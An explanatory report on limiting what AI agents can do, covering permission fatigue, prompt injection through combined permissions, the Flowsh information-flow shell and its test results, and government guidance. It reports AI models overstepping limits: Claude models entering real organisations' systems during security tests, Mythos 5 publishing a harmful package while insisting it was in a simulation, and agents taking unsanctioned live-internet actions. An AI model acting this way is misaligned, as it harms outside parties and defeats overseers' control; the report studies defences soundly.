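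Approval requests have a different weakness, which is that people get used to clicking yes. Users approve 97 percent of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97 percent of requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But NIST warns of "consent fatigue", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem. Anthropic now has a classifier review Claude Code's actions by default on several plans, and reports that this did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability.

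### Why the name of a tool reveals so little

A permission for "calculator" covers little more than arithmetic, but a permission for "run code" describes almost nothing about what the tool can do, because an agent with a code interpreter can write whatever program the task seems to need. An export-control entry for interpreters has the same problem.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, points out that an agent with a computer and a browser can do anything a person can do with them. The same browser permission lets the agent look up a train timetable and, if it is logged in to the right service, delete a company's customer records.

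Permissions work better on phones. An Android developer knows what the app is for, chooses from a fixed set of permissions and shows them to the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an agent has no equivalent of this developer. The user sets the task in everyday language, and the task can change during the conversation. To give the agent only the permissions it needs, someone would have to translate each new instruction into exact technical limits, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

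Removing tools still helps. IMDA advises operators to give an agent only the minimum it needs. In its example, a programming assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need web search. Without web search, the assistant never reads text that strangers post online, which removes one source of trouble without losing much. But if the assistant can still run code, the operator can't tell from the shorter list what else it can do.

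### Harmless permissions that combine

An AI office assistant might be allowed to read its user's private files, read public web pages and send messages. Each permission is ordinary, but the combination is risky because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it will read. A model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as a single stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

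| What the assistant may do | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Read private files | It has confidential material but no way to pass it on |
| Read web pages | A page can mislead it, but it has nothing confidential |
| Send messages | It can send a mistaken message |
| Read files and send messages | It can send a confidential file to the wrong person by mistake |
| Read web pages and send messages | An outsider can get it to send messages in its user's name |
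| Read files and web pages | An outsider can distort its work on the files, and its web requests may reveal something about them |
| Do all three | An outsider can get it to send out confidential files |

An administrator who approves the permissions on three different days may never think about the bottom row. A list of 20 tools requires 20 decisions, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A single broad tool can also supply several of these abilities, so an agent with only one tool on its list may already be in the bottom row.

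*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyzes eleven real attacks on agent products and finds that all of them involved a failure to control the flow of information. Excessive permissions contributed to more than half. A sandbox determines whether an agent can access information, but not what the agent does with it afterward.

### Limiting effects instead of tools

An operator can instead limit the outcome, whichever tool the agent uses. Spending is the simplest case. A cap enforced by the payment service applies whether the agent pays through a browser or a shopping tool. But a limit of $50 per purchase would still allow 100 purchases at $49 each, totaling $4,900, so the operator also needs a limit on the total.

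Network access is harder to control with a list of permitted addresses, because contacting the same address can be harmless or harmful. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching a public web page, which is normally acceptable unless the request contains confidential data. A list can only allow the site, which risks leaking that data, or block it, which also stops acceptable requests.

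IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. It suggests the same when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Asking only in these cases saves people's attention for the decisions that matter most. IMDA adds that each request should be short and clear, without long logs.

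The most ambitious approach is information-flow control, which restricts where data may go. Software labels each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent produces inherits the restrictions of all the data used to make it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If either document came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

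In tests, Flowsh allowed a network request if everything that had influenced it came from trusted sources, or if the recipient was allowed to read all the data involved. Under this rule, the office assistant could send a private file at its user's request, because nothing untrusted had influenced the assistant. It could also send a colleague facts from a public web page, because anyone may read them. But if it had read both the private file and the web page, it would need approval to message an outsider.

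This rule catches the case in the bottom row of the table and interferes little with the others. But an outsider could still get the assistant to send unwanted messages in its user's name, since that requires no confidential data. The assistant could also send a private file to the wrong person by mistake. Requiring approval for messages to new recipients would help with both risks.

### How much useful work do such limits cost?

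Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, built Flowsh, a shell through which an agent runs commands on a computer. Reading a command isn't a reliable way to predict what it will do, so Flowsh monitors which files and networks the command uses as it runs. It holds file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them, and it checks network requests before sending them because they can't be taken back.

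The researchers tested it on 17 office tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, and on the 89 command-line tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol attempted each task three times. For the security test, the researchers created 19 attacks by planting text in emails, web pages and similar material. They assumed that once the planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the test measured only the limits around the model and not the model's own resistance to manipulation.

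Researchers compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with a simpler labeling system that treated the output of every command as untrusted and confidential. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve requests.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 100% | 94% | 78% |
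| Standard sandbox, which protects key files and allows commonly used sites | 8% | 76% | 65% |
| Strict sandbox, which makes files read-only and allows only software repositories | 0% | 47% | 2% |
| Simpler labeling | 0% | 35% | 21% |
| Flowsh | 0% | 59% | 62% |

The strict sandbox stopped every attack but was almost useless for command-line work. Flowsh was equally secure and far more useful, but with it the agent completed only 30 of 51 attempts at office tasks, compared with 48 with the lax sandbox. All of the failures were in tasks that combined confidential data with untrusted data, where the agent completed 6 of 27 attempts. These are the dangerous tasks, but they also include obvious uses for an assistant, such as comparing one's own plans with what other people have written.

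Human approval recovered most of the loss. With an approver, Flowsh completed 45 of the 51 office attempts and made 1.2 approval requests per completed attempt. The lax sandbox completed 49 but made 6.7 requests per completed attempt, because it asked a person about everything it could not guarantee was safe. The difference in requests was larger in command-line work, where Flowsh made 0.4 and the lax sandbox made 9.7, although Flowsh completed 68 percent of attempts and the lax sandbox 78 percent.

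The experiment used an ideal approver who refused every harmful request and accepted all the others. Someone who approves nearly everything out of habit would let most of the attacks through. Fewer requests should make it easier to pay attention, and in 39 of 45 attacks the first request was about the attack itself, but the researchers did not test this with real people.

The security results also depend on correct labels. The researchers labeled software repositories, from which programmers download shared code, as trusted. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but outsiders can publish code in some of them. The other drawbacks were modest. Commands took 0.4 to 1 second in Flowsh instead of less than a tenth of a second, and 21 command-line attempts failed because Flowsh shuts down background programs that the tasks needed.

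### When stated limits differ from real ones

Limits on effects work only if the environment enforces them. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests. It found a fourth incident in August and published a fuller assessment in September.

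In each test, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the environment, which an outside partner had built, left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, so they didn't limit which systems the model could target.

Anthropic reports that the models responded to this differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often, so clear instructions about scope would probably have helped.

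They might not have been enough for Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

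In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A list of the agent's tools would not have revealed the failed isolation, because the list could have been the same whether or not the internet was connected. In general, a limit on permissions in an agent's environment doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, as a limit in its instructions does.

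The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth case. A second search covered 481 million records, 9.2 million of which needed closer review, and found nothing else as serious. In later checks of Anthropic's monitoring tools, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, but it has given METR access to investigate independently.

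An environment can also work as designed and still allow too much. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes tests at the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs. The testers had given the agents more ability to act than they meant them to use, so the agents did not have to escape from the sandbox. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, models got past isolation controls. An operator therefore has to check what an environment allows as well as whether its barriers hold.

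### What governments have proposed

Singapore published its framework in January 2026. The government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance for organizations. Besides giving agents the minimum tools and requiring approval for irreversible acts, IMDA recommends that people not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also recommends mapping how untrusted data moves through a system, much as information-flow control does automatically. IMDA acknowledges that current authorization systems mostly use fixed permissions, while agents may need permissions that change with the task and level of risk.

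In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). Drawing on the comments, NIST later recommended short-lived, narrow credentials in a blog post and said that many of the standards for them already exist.

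In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It recommends giving agents only the access they need, stating the scope of each task, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway and, "where possible", using a strict list of allowed network connections. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently, a sensible assumption after that summer's incidents.

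Other guidance from government agencies recommends lists of approved tools, trusted registries for outside components and human-readable logs of tool use, according to TechInformed. Each organization would choose the tools on its own list. None of this guidance is binding, and no country appears to have a binding rule that lists the tools an AI agent may use. The AI laws discussed earlier apply to agents based on the model's training compute or how people use the model.

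### What could a rule on tools check?

An inspector could easily compare an agent's tools with an official list, but would learn little from their names. Two companies might each declare a tool called "data analysis". One company's tool might calculate averages from a spreadsheet, while the other's runs any code the model writes. The inspector would also have to find the agents. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the company Token Security, in which 82 percent of businesses had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about.

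A rule on effects would give inspectors more to test. They could try to reach a forbidden address from inside the agent's environment, use a credential after it should have expired, or attempt a payment above the cap. They could also check that the software asks for approval before a permanent deletion and keeps complete logs. Anthropic's partner would probably have found the open connection by running the first test before the exercises started, with far less work than searching 481 million records.

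These tests show whether a company's limits work, but not whether the company chose the right ones. Someone still has to decide which files are confidential, which sources are trustworthy and how much an agent may spend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it an open research problem to verify that a technical policy matches what users and operators intended. A regulator could require companies to record and explain these choices, but it would often have to rely on the companies' judgment.

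A list of permitted tools would be adequate for some narrow agents. An agent that books medical appointments might need only to see free times, make a booking and cancel one. If each tool does only one of these things, the list is close to a full description of what the agent can do, and an inspector could test every function in an afternoon. The list would have to exclude browsers and code interpreters, so this approach would not suit programming agents or general office assistants.
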